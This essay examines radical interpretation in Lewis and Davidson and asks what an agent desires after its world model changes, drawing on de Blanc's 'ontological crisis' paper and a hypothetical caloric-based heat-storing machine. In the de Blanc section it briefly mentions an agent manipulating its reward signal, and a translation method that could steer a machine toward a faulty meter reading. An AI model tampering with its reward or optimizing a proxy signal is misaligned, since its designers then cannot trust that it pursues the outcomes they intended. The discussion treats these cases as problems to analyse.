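# Radical interpretation and what an agent desires after its beliefs change

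## Radical interpretation and the question a new world model raises

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, desires and means from facts that do not mention its beliefs, desires or meanings. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the problem its best-known forms in the early 1970s. Both thought that solving it would help explain what beliefs and desires are. According to interpretationism, for an agent to have certain beliefs and desires is for those beliefs and desires to make the best sense of the agent. The content of a belief is the condition under which it is true, and the content of a desire is the condition under which it is satisfied. A theory of radical interpretation has to explain how the states of a physical thing come to have contents.

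Radical interpretation becomes harder when the agent replaces its model of the world. The agent may want something that its old model represents but its new model does not, or that the new model divides into several things. It is then unclear what the agent wants, and whether it wanted the same thing all along.

### Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) posed the problem about a man called Karl. He imagined an interpreter who knows the whole truth about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and how all of this would have gone in different circumstances. The interpreter knows nothing yet about Karl's mind and must use the physical facts to "solve for the rest".

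The rest has three parts: Karl's beliefs and desires as the interpreter would express them, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. The first two need separate treatment because an interpreter could discover that Karl accepts the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" without yet knowing that Karl believes snow is white.

Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones. He says this is not a question about how anyone could find those facts out, and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising it. He presupposes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or desire. So where the physical facts don't determine an answer, the interpreter has not missed a further fact. Lewis's statement of the problem leaves open whether the physical facts allow one correct solution or many.

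On this account, the common-sense theory of persons that everybody already uses determines what Karl believes and desires. It consists of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to the evidence of the senses and to behaviour. If Karl's arm goes up, a correct solution should ascribe to him beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up. It should also be charitable, which means roughly that he should believe and desire what it would make sense for him to believe and desire. For Lewis, these principles both guide the interpreter and define the subject matter, because something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to them. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) lists "interpretivism" among the topics on which myths about Lewis have grown up, and emphasizes this definitional step. On Elliott's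 reading, Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever inner states play the roles that common sense describes, and the theory of content assigns contents to those states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson modelled radical interpretation on W. V. Quine's thought experiment of radical translation, in which a linguist must translate a wholly unknown language from the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. Davidson's interpreter also knows which sentences a speaker holds true, but not what they mean. In the stock example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out, the speaker holds "Gavagai!" true when a rabbit is in view. Davidson's later *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* took as basic which of two uninterpreted sentences an agent would prefer to be true. Holding true and preferring true are both attitudes,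 so Davidson's interpreter starts with some knowledge of the agent's mind, while Lewis's starts with none.

Lewis regarded Davidson's problem as part of his own, but doubted that it was the right part to start with because it relies too heavily on language. He preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, using his evidence and all his behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. In the first step, speech counts as just more behaviour. This order suits an agent that never speaks. Davidson would have objected to the idea of such an agent, since he argued that only creatures with a language have thoughts. Ludwig reports in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that most philosophers disagree with Davidson, and identifies the weak point of one of his arguments as the claim that behaviour without speech can never be rich enough to support a whole web of attitudes.

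### Beliefs and desires as numbers

A proposition is what a "that" clause expresses, something that can be true or false. A patient may believe that she will get well and also want to get well. Ludwig notes of a similar case that the two attitudes have the same content. A possible world is a complete way things might be. In some worlds the patient is well by Friday and in others she is not, and philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true.

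Credence is degree of belief. A woman deciding whether to walk to a café might think it fairly likely to be open, with credence 0.7 that it is and 0.3 that it is not. A function P represents her credences by distributing a total of 1 over all possible worlds.

Utility measures how much she wants a world to be the actual one. Suppose her utility function U assigns 10 to worlds where she gets coffee at the café, 5 to worlds where she stays at home with tea, and −2 to worlds where she walks to the café and finds the door locked. The zero and unit of U are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, so U would still describe the same desires if every score were doubled or increased by 3.

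Expected utility combines the two. It is the average of the utilities, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is. For walking to the café it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4, which beats the 5 for staying at home, so she walks. The version that Elliott uses to set out Lewis's theory gives the strength of an agent's desire for any proposition p as

$V(p) = \sum_w P(w \mid p)\,U(w)$

where P(w | p) is the agent's credence in the world w on the supposition that p is true.

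The woman wants the coffee, let us suppose, simply because she likes it. She wants to walk only because she believes that walking will get her coffee. Her desire for coffee is therefore basic, and her desire to walk is derived. Similarly, Ludwig's driver steps on the brakes to stop the car, and if he no longer believed that the brakes worked, he would no longer want to press the pedal. Suppose a friend now writes that the café is probably shut, and the woman's credence that it is open falls to 0.1. The walk is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so she stays at home. She has lost her derived desire, but her basic desires have not changed. All learning works this way in the simplified model that Elliott reconstructs from Lewis, with evidence changing P but not U. Lewis knew that people's basic desires do change over time, and he counted this omission among the model's "dire" oversimplifications.

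An interpreter who watches the woman set off cannot infer her utilities from that alone. Someone with a credence of only 0.3 that the café is open, but a utility of 25 for the coffee, would also set off, since the walk would be worth 6.1 to her. As Davidson describes it, choice results from two unknowns, belief and value, and knowing either would reveal the other. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who founded this kind of decision theory, found a way to separate the two. The interpreter first uses simple choices to find a proposition that the agent considers exactly as likely as its negation. The interpreter can then use bets on that proposition to measure the agent's utilities, and use those utilities to work out all her other credences.

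Davidson objects, however, that Ramsey's method assumes the interpreter already knows which propositions the agent is choosing between. This seems harmless when the options are coffee and tea, but less so when a single option falls under several descriptions and nobody knows which of them matters to the agent.

### Two readings of a utility function

So far U has been a function that the interpreter writes down. "Utility function" can also mean a quantity that the agent itself computes. For example, a route planner on a phone adds up the minutes for each route and picks the route with the smallest total. An engineer could point to where the program stores these totals in the phone's memory.

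Lewis did not suppose that Karl contains anything of the sort. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he thought it unlikely that a real person could store or process functions so rich in information, although somebody who did have them would not act very differently from the rest of us. Elliott explains the alternative by comparison with temperature. Some things are hotter than others, and numbers are a convenient way to keep track of those relations, but a kettle at 100 °C does not have the number 100 written inside it. In the same way, an interpreter assigns contents to Karl's states to keep track of their causes and effects. If one state produces more coffee-directed behaviour than another, then other things being equal it should be assigned a utility function that scores worlds with coffee more highly. Lewis thought it a plausible guess that the brain also holds inner representations, but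 he did not make that guess part of what it is to have a desire.

A stored quantity may not match a good description of what the system is after. If a bug made the route planner pick the largest total instead of the smallest, the stored quantity would still be minutes, but the description that made sense of its choices would be that it goes for the slowest route. The two also differ in scope. The planner's total depends only on what appears on its map, whereas the function U covers every possible world, as Elliott stresses, and so scores worlds that differ in ways the agent has never represented.

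### The heat-storing machine

A hypothetical machine has the job of storing heat. Its model of the world treats heat as many eighteenth-century chemists did, as a fluid called caloric that flows from hot things into cold ones. The machine estimates how much caloric each option would put into a tank and takes the option with the highest estimate. It has only ever filled large tanks that stay at 300 K (about 27 °C), and its meter has always been accurate.

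Modern physics distinguishes three quantities that the caloric model treats as one: the energy added to the tank, the entropy added (for a tank at a steady temperature, the heat added divided by that temperature), and the reading on the meter. At 300 K the distinction makes no practical difference. An option that adds 60 kJ of energy adds 0.20 kJ/K of entropy and moves the meter to 60, and an option that adds 90 kJ adds 0.30 kJ/K and moves it to 90. Each quantity is a fixed multiple of the others, so all three rank the options the same way. They also rank gambles between options the same way, because averaging preserves the proportions.

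Now the machine acquires a better model, which represents energy, entropy and meter readings separately and does not include caloric. An operator offers the machine three tanks, each large enough to stay at its own temperature.

| Option | Energy added | Temperature | Entropy added | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 kJ | 400 K | 0.25 kJ/K | 100 |
| B | 84 kJ | 280 K | 0.30 kJ/K | 84 |
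| C | 70 kJ | 350 K | 0.20 kJ/K | 120 (faulty meter) |

The new model is correct about all of this, including the fault in C's meter. An agent that desires energy will prefer A, and one that desires a high reading will prefer C. An agent that desires entropy will prefer B, because the lower temperature there more than makes up for the smaller amount of heat.

This is not what happened to the woman and the café. Her friend's message moved her credence between possibilities that she already told apart. The machine's old model had no way to represent an option with more energy and less entropy, so the change is a world-model revision: a change in the kinds of thing the model represents, beyond any change in how probable the machine finds them. (The researcher Peter de Blanc calls the trouble this makes for an agent with goals stated in the old terms an ontological crisis.)

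Inspecting the machine's program does not settle what it wanted while it was filling tanks at 300 K, or what it wants now. The program computed an amount of caloric, and the new model has no such variable. The old score has to be connected to something in the new model, which could be energy, entropy or the meter. Any of these connections would reproduce every choice the machine has ever made, so its record of choices does not settle the question either. Perhaps it wanted caloric, the fluid itself, in which case no tank has ever held any of what it wanted and none of the three on offer will. If it now takes A, that might be because it wanted energy from the start, or because it came to want energy only when its model changed.

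## Fit with behaviour and evidence

The heat-storing machine's past choices don't determine what it wanted. In Lewis's theory, what an agent would have done after different evidence also counts. The clearest statement of this is a simplified model in Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983).

### The model

Karl is about to go out and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He wants to stay dry but would rather not carry anything. His utility function U assigns 10 to worlds where he stays dry without the umbrella, 8 to worlds where he stays dry with it, and 0 to worlds where he gets wet. The umbrella always works, so he gets wet only if it rains and he has left it at home.

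In this model P represents the credences that Karl starts from, before any evidence arrives. Suppose P divides its total of 1 as follows.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Dark sky | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Karl now looks out and sees a dark sky. In the model he responds by conditionalising: he drops the worlds with a clear sky and scales up the others in proportion until they total 1 again. If the evidence is e, then each world w where e is true gets the new credence

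$P(w \mid e) = P(w) / P(e)$

and every other world gets 0. The worlds with a dark sky had a total of 0.40, so Karl's credence in rain is now 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. A clear sky would have brought it to 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. P therefore contains more than a list of what Karl believes at one time. It also contains his dispositions to form beliefs as evidence comes in.

The strength of Karl's desire for a proposition p is the same kind of average as before, now restricted to worlds where his evidence e is true as well:

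$V_e(p) = \sum_w P(w \mid p \wedge e)\,U(w)$

Let p be the proposition that Karl leaves the umbrella at home, and assume that his leaving it is no evidence about the weather. Under a clear sky, leaving it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and taking it is worth 8, so he leaves it. Under a dark sky, leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so he takes it. He would also take it if he went out without looking at the sky, because his credence in rain would then be 0.3 and leaving the umbrella would be worth 7. U is the same in all three cases, and only his derived desire to have the umbrella with him changes.

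For Lewis, P and U rationalise a piece of behaviour after evidence e if no alternative is more desirable according to V_e. P and U fit Karl if every e that he might receive would put him into a state that causes behaviour which P and U rationalise after e. The definition allows ties, so when Karl's credence in rain is 0.2 and both options are worth 8, he fits the model whichever he picks.

Besides changes in basic desires, the model omits intentions and the limits of people's logical ability. It also omits the egocentric side of belief and desire. For example, Karl wants to stay dry himself, and would still want this even if he had forgotten who he was.

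### What Karl would have done

Suppose that Monday was clear and Karl left the umbrella, and that Tuesday was dark and he took it. The obvious explanation is that he expected rain on Tuesday, but his choices would also fit if he had come to like umbrellas overnight, so that by Tuesday staying dry with one was worth 12 to him. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls it a familiar difficulty that an interpreter can square almost any beliefs with a person's behaviour by adjusting the desires, and almost any desires by adjusting the beliefs. The woman's walk to the café raised the same difficulty.

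The interpreter can separate these two explanations by asking what Karl would have done on Tuesday under a clear sky. He would still have taken an umbrella if he had come to like them, since taking one would have had a utility of 12 and leaving it a utility of 9, but he would have left it behind if his utilities had not changed.

A stubborn interpreter might answer that Karl now values carrying an umbrella under a dark sky at 12 but still values carrying one under a clear sky at 8. We could expose this mistake by observing Karl under a dark sky when a forecast he trusts has lowered his credence in rain to 0.05. Observing him under a clear sky would not expose it.

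| Evidence on Tuesday | Credence in rain | Leaving the umbrella | Taking it, if his utilities are unchanged | Taking it, if he likes umbrellas | Taking it, if he likes them under dark skies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sky | 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Clear sky | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Dark sky, trusted forecast of no rain | 0.05 | 9.5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

If Karl would leave the umbrella at home in the last two cases, then of these three assignments only the one with unchanged utilities fits him, even though he never faced either case. In a 1980 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis held that certain initial credences and basic values are a person's own because together they rationalise what he is disposed to do, including what he would have been disposed to do if his experiences had been different. Elliott's own example is a fear of clowns. Part of having that fear is being disposed to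 run from red noses and silly shoes, and a man can have it even if he never meets a clown.

What the heat-storing machine would have done with tanks at other temperatures also helps determine what it wanted, even though nobody had ever offered it such a tank. Counting this hypothetical behaviour rules out many rival interpretations of an agent, but not all. Lewis argued that some quite perverse assignments of beliefs and desires predict the same behaviour as reasonable ones, whatever evidence the agent receives.

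### Connecting one state to the next

Elliott finds two principles in Lewis's definition, one partial and one full. Under the partial principle, a state counts as having the beliefs and desires given by P and U only if anyone in that state who then received evidence e would go on to maximise expected utility, as measured by U and by P conditionalised on e. The full principle adds that the person's resulting state must itself count as having the beliefs given by P conditionalised on e and the desires given by U.

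Karl's situation on Tuesday illustrates the difference. He is standing in the doorway and has seen the dark sky. It is too late for him to learn anything else, and for simplicity we can ignore everything he will do after that morning. His only relevant disposition now is to take the umbrella. The partial principle allows an interpreter to say that he expects rain or, equally, that he likes umbrellas. The principle also applies to his state before he looked outside, but it does not connect the interpretations of the two states. An interpreter could therefore say that Karl disliked carrying umbrellas until he saw the sky and has enjoyed it ever since.

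The full principle forbids this. Suppose that in the doorway Karl assigns 12 to staying dry with an umbrella. Evidence changes P but not U, so he must have assigned it 12 before he looked outside, and he would still have done so if the sky had been clear. Leaving the umbrella can never be worth more than 10 to him, so he would have taken it under a clear sky too, whatever he thought about the chance of rain. But he would have left it at home, so the interpretation fails. What Karl would have chosen under a clear sky therefore helps to determine what he wants in the doorway, even though he never saw one.

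If a change in the machine's model of the world is just one more effect of evidence, the full principle requires the machine to have the same basic desires before and after the change. The tank it picks from A, B and C is then a clue to what it wanted while it was filling tanks at 300 K. But the principle has this consequence only because the simplified model leaves out changes in basic desires. So nobody can use the principle as it stands to show that the machine's desires survived the change, because that is one of the principle's assumptions.

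### Inner states and the agent's kind

In *Radical Interpretation* Lewis wrote as if the interpreter assigns beliefs and desires to Karl directly from his behaviour and sensory evidence. The paper's principle connecting desires with behaviour mentions only how Karl in fact behaves, not how he would behave. Lewis later called the paper "too behaviouristic", in a letter that Elliott quotes. The sort of behaviourist he had in mind thinks that wanting coffee is just a pattern in what a person is disposed to do, whereas Lewis thought that desires are inner states that cause behaviour. He blamed the paper's tone partly on its origin in a conversation with Davidson, to whom he had conceded too much.

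In a postscript to the paper, Lewis (1983, *Philosophical Papers*) also complains that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, as though Karl were the only one of his kind. He compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what it does in calculators of this model. A calculator with a factory defect can be in the same hardware state, but there the state has abnormal effects. Someone who examined only the defective calculator would have no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis thinks it is still right to say that the number is in register 17, because storing that number is the state's role in the 58C generally.

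Lewis says the same about people. Karl might desire fame even though nothing he would ever do suggests it, because he is in a physical state that in most human beings plays the role of a desire for fame. A totally paralysed woman can want coffee for the same reason. An interpreter therefore needs a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to any member of the kind based on that member's total physical state. The correct scheme is the one that does best across the whole population, at different times and in circumstances that might have arisen. Karl has whatever attitudes that scheme assigns to him, even if another interpretation would make better sense of him considered alone.

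Exceptional cases must be rare, since a state that hardly ever played the role of a desire for fame would not be that desire. If several schemes do equally well and disagree about Karl, his attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree. His attitudes can also be indeterminate if it is unclear which of several broader and narrower groups is Karl's kind.

The physical facts that determine Karl's desires therefore include facts about other people. Stalnaker points this out because Lewis also wanted contents to depend only on what is in the head. A particle-for-particle duplicate of Karl that belonged to a different kind of creature might not share his beliefs and desires. Lewis called his position a compromise, since Karl's state is intrinsic to him but counts as a desire for fame partly because of facts outside him.

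The heat-storing machine could be one of a thousand from the same factory. If most of the others have worked with tanks at many temperatures, and the inner state that guides their choices usually leads them to the tank that takes in the most energy, then on Lewis's account we have a reason to interpret the same state in our machine as a desire for energy, even though it has only worked with tanks at 300 K. If there is just one such machine, an interpreter can use only that machine's states and dispositions. Lewis allowed that people too might turn out to differ so much in their hardware that the relevant kind contained only Karl, as he is and as he might have been.

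### Davidson's unified theory

Davidson's problem was harder because he treated meaning as a third unknown, alongside belief and desire. His unified theory of 1980 starts from preferences between uninterpreted sentences. He could not use Ramsey's bets because the interpreter would have to describe them in words that the agent understands.

Davidson instead used the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which doesn't require bets. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences among the same propositions that they believe to some degree, and they rank those propositions by the average written above as V. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some pair of functions P and U yields exactly those preferences. Davidson proposed applying this result to sentences.

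Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that the interpreter first has to find out which sentences the agent builds from others with words like "not" and "and". Davidson looks for a single expression meaning "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because the other connecting words can be defined from it. For example, "not X" amounts to "not both X and X".

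An interpreter can identify such an expression from the agent's preferences. The desirability of a logical truth is an average of the desirabilities of X and not-X, so an agent who is unsure about X and ranks it above a logical truth must rank not-X below that truth. Once the interpreter has worked out this structure, Bolker's theorem is supposed to make it possible to calculate how strongly the agent believes each sentence, and so which sentences she holds true. Finally, following the principle of charity, the interpreter assigns the meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

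Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt several of these steps. When an agent picks one sentence over another, it is not obvious how an interpreter could tell whether she wants it to be true or only believes that it is. They also report the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that Bolker's theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

### Do options and evidence have to come first?

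Their main target includes Lewis's version of radical interpretation as well as Davidson's. They think the best argument that either is possible depends on theorems like Bolker's, and that no existing theorem can support that argument.

A problem for Jeffrey's theory is that an agent's preferences determine only the product of credence and desirability. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an agent, Karla, and two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career (X), and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career (Y). Here are two assignments of credence and desirability to X and Y, with invented numbers, on a scale where a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0.

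| | Credence in X | Desirability of X | Credence in Y | Desirability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is likelier | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X is likelier | 0.7 | about 0.86 | 0.625 | 0.4 |

The product of credence and desirability is 0.6 for X and 0.25 for Y in both rows, and in both rows Karla prefers X. The lower row is obtained from the upper one by multiplying each proposition's credence by 1 + 0.5V, where V is its desirability in the upper row, and dividing its desirability by the same amount. Doing this to every proposition preserves all of Karla's preferences, as long as every desirability is above −2. But the two rows differ on which of X and Y she thinks more likely, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no reason to doubt that there is a fact about that.

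Other decision theorists have found ways to determine P, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps an interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences about acts that would bring about the same outcome whatever happened. One such act would have the same outcome whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity survived another 200,000 years, and it is hard to believe that a person must have a preference about an act like that to have any beliefs at all. James Joyce determines P by adding facts about which propositions the agent is more confident of, but these are among the facts about her mind that the interpreter was trying to discover.

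This raises a worry about circularity, which applies to the umbrella example as much as to any theorem. To judge whether Karl's belief in rain is reasonable, an interpreter has to know what his evidence was and what he thought before he got it. The interpreter also has to know what Karl took his options to be in order to judge whether he picked the best one. If Karl thinks he left the umbrella on a train, he has not chosen to go out without it. But facts about what Karl saw and what he thought he could do are already facts about his mind, and the interpreter may not start from those.

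Elliott replies that the interpreter does not need to know them first, because Lewis meant experiences, options, beliefs and desires to be worked out together. In the same way, x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 can be solved without knowing either number in advance. Lewis thought that a state which round things typically cause is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. But it is a poor candidate if it does not also lead to the beliefs and behaviour expected of somebody who had just seen something round. Karl's behaviour therefore helps to determine what he saw.

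Elliott treats options in the same way, using the option-fatalist, a character from J. Robert G. Williams's work. She is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she in fact does. Her behaviour alone could never refute this interpretation of her, because the only option she believes she has is always the best one. But hardly anyone with reasonable initial beliefs and a lifetime of ordinary experience would come to believe this, so an interpreter can normally set the interpretation aside.

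He also denies that Lewis ever wanted to read preferences off choices. A cyclist sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, failing that to carry on and let the other go round him, and least of all to stop. If he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and then he would stop rather than carry on. Losing that option gave him evidence about the other cyclist, so we can infer what he wanted beforehand from his choice only if we take that evidence into account.

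This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it is less clear that it deals with Karla. The two assignments in her table agree about her preferences now. They would still agree after any evidence she might receive, because the desirability of p after evidence e is the desirability of p and e together, so asking what she would do in other circumstances doesn't help. Elliott never claimed that preferences were enough, and he points out that Lewis also relied on presumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and desire. Those presumptions would have to favour one row of the table. If they did not, Lewis would say that it is indeterminate which of X and Y Karla thinks more likely, whereas Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who take her to have a definite opinion, would say that radical interpretation had failed.

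If Elliott is right, the interpreter of the heat-storing machine must also work out the content of the machine's evidence. While the machine was filling tanks at 300 K, a meter reading of 60 might have made it more confident that 60 kJ of energy had gone into the tank, or that a certain amount of caloric had. The interpreter cannot take the content of this evidence as given and use it to discover what the machine wanted, because each depends partly on the other.

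## World-model revision and two ways to interpret the agent afterwards

The heat-storing machine replaced a model containing caloric with one containing energy, entropy and meter readings. An agent can revise its world model in several ways, and the type of revision affects what an interpreter can say about the agent's desires.

### Refinement, replacement and loss

A collector who wants jade may learn that the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This is a refinement, in which one kind in the old model splits into several in the new one. All her jade is still jade, but if a dealer offers her a choice between a piece of jadeite and a piece of nephrite, her desire for jade doesn't determine which she prefers.

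In a replacement, a new scheme describes the same things as the old one, but its kinds don't correspond neatly to the old kinds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's goal does too. Somebody then gives the agent a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

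In a loss, the thing the agent wants does not exist. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that their old goals have become obsolete or even nonsensical.

An agent can keep pursuing something after it has almost stopped believing that the thing exists. Suppose the heat-storing machine wants only caloric, the fluid itself, and still has a credence of 0.01 that the fluid exists. Every option scores 0 in the worlds without caloric, so only the worlds with caloric affect how the machine ranks its options. It will therefore keep choosing as if the caloric theory were true. Its options become equally good only if its credence in caloric falls to 0.

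The machine's revision could count as a split, a replacement or a loss. If the machine wanted heat in some broad sense, the quantity it wanted has split into energy and entropy. If we compare the two theories as wholes, one has replaced the other. If the machine wanted the fluid, it has lost what it wanted. Whether anything was lost depends on what the machine wanted, so an interpreter can't classify the revision first and work out what happened to the desire afterwards.

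### De Blanc's procedure

In de Blanc's paper, a utility function assigns a score to each state of the agent's model. When the agent adopts a new model, the function has no scores for the new states. The agent may then predict the results of its actions very well and still have no way to rank them.

Designers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its sensory inputs, since these stay the same when the model changes. For example, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI maximises the values that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about changes in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the reward signal, which is only a proxy for those changes.

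He proposes instead to translate each new state back into the old model. For every new state s, a map φ gives a probability to each old state t. The score of s is then the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities:

$U'(s) = \sum_t \varphi(t \mid s)\,U(t)$

To find φ, de Blanc treats each model as a finite set of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for which sensor readings each state produces. He looks for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that either model can be used to simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of an action in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back. A good pair of maps makes these predictions accurate in both directions and preserves the predicted sensor readings. De Blanc measures the errors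 by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. A computer search then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, which does not depend on how the states are named.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result matched the cells as follows. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

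| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as de Blanc thinks it should, but this is an easy case because the agent can see when it has arrived. The last column is more worrying. New cell 3 scores about 0.5 because it resembles two old cells equally well, not because of how much the agent wants to be there, so an uncertain translation is counted as a half-strength desire.

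The procedure could go wrong in another way with the heat-storing machine. Suppose its old model linked each amount of caloric with exactly one meter reading. Tank C has a faulty meter that will read 120, so a translation that preserves sensor readings will treat a full tank C as containing 120 units of caloric, and the machine would take C. De Blanc wanted to avoid goals about sensory inputs, but his procedure might bring them back when only sensor readings distinguish the old model's states. He calls his method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

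Colthurst (2013), in a blog post about the paper, accepts the problem but doubts that a translated utility function is what the agent really wants. He imagines a robot on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The robot wants to get as far along as possible, so position x has a score of x. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. If each new position takes the score of the old position that contains it, all the positions from 30 to 39 score 3. The robot gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39, but gains a whole unit by taking one more step to 40.

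Colthurst thinks that the robot would want a smoother score, such as x/10. He suggests requiring the new scores within each old position to average to the old score, then choosing among the remaining functions using "meta-preferences" for qualities such as smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. Many very different functions satisfy the averaging rule. For example, reversing the smooth scores inside each group of ten would make the robot prefer being at 30 to being at 39, without changing any of the averages. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the meta-preferences, which the old utility function does not supply.

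He also thinks an agent rarely has to construct φ from scratch, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how its quantities relate to the old ones. For example, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light and also explained how to combine them. This seems right, but it would not help the heat-storing machine much. Modern physics explains why energy, entropy and meter readings all tracked the machine's estimates at 300 K, which gives the machine three good translations of "caloric" and no reason to prefer one.

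### Utility functions that cover every world

De Blanc's problem arises because the agent replaces one model with another, which an agent of a different design would never do. Suppose a machine starts with a fixed prior, meaning credences in all the hypotheses it will ever consider. If all of these hypotheses are about caloric, and its utility function is too, then evidence can only move credence from one caloric hypothesis to another. The machine may become more and more confused. If its hypotheses are rich enough, it may instead come to describe modern physics as very complicated behaviour of caloric. Its utility function still applies in both cases, but the outcomes that score highly may no longer be the ones its designers had in mind. De Blanc suggests a similar approach for practical use, in which programmers could specify many models in advance and translate the utility function into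 all of them before switching the agent on.

Lewis's U avoids the problem for a different reason. It assigns a score to every possible world, so a change of model cannot leave it undefined. Worlds where a tank gains more energy and less entropy already had scores while the machine was still filling tanks at 300 K, even though its model could not represent those worlds.

We now have to say which function over worlds is the machine's. One function scores worlds by the energy in the tanks and another by the entropy, and both are complete. A third can be built from an example in Lewis's discussion of causation in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Lewis takes heat to be whatever occupies the "heat-role", meaning whatever shows itself in the familiar ways heat does. Molecular motion occupies that role in our world, but caloric fluid does in other possible worlds. An interpreter could therefore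 score each world by the amount of whatever occupies the heat-role there. A machine with this utility function would have lost nothing when it gave up caloric. But energy and entropy each fill part of the role that caloric had in the old model, so this function might not determine whether A or B is better.

### Possibilities the agent had never considered

It may seem unjustified to attribute to the machine definite desires about a distinction it could not draw. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about belief when discussing awareness growth, which happens when someone first thinks of a possibility. The decision theorist Richard Bradley holds that people can have attitudes only towards propositions they are aware of. If the same is true of desires, the machine's U had gaps after all, and de Blanc's problem returns.

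Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two examples against Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Bradley defends. Under this rule, when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, her credences in the possibilities she had already considered should stay in the same proportions. In one example, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and has credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. It then occurs to her that there might be another tenant. Until then, she was as confident that the singer was a tenant as that it was Bob. The rule requires these two credences to stay equal, which leaves no credence for the singer being the other tenant.

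She would more naturally keep the landlord and Bob equally likely to be the singer, with a credence of, say, 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant. Her credence that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

In the other example, someone believes that the tails side of a fair ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so he has a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in a lion. He then becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If he treated the coin as the guest treated the singers, he would keep heads and the lion equally likely. Tails now also includes Stonehenge, so he would think tails more likely than heads. He should instead keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and split the 0.5 for tails between the lion and Stonehenge.

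The credences in the two examples start with the same structure, but the reasonable responses differ. Mahtani concludes that something else about each person must explain the difference, and proposes that people have dispositional attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. Suppose the guest suddenly learns that there is another tenant. She might be only mildly surprised if the flat looked like communal housing, but she would be astonished if Bob and his landlord were close friends whose home she knew well. Mahtani thinks an earlier difference in attitude explains the different reactions.

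De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness growth does not call for a new theory of belief, because orthodox Bayesianism, on which rational people change their credences by conditionalising, is particularly well suited to it. Stefánsson reports that he and Katie Steele find hardly any general rules of rationality for awareness growth, but surprisingly strict rules for how people who foresee it may expect to respond.

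Mahtani's argument is about credences, but a similar one seems to work for desires. Two machines might make the same choices at 300 K, but after learning the same physics, one would take A and the other B. An interpreter who takes these dispositions into account can say that the machines wanted different things all along, although neither could have represented the difference. This supports Lewis's use of a complete U.

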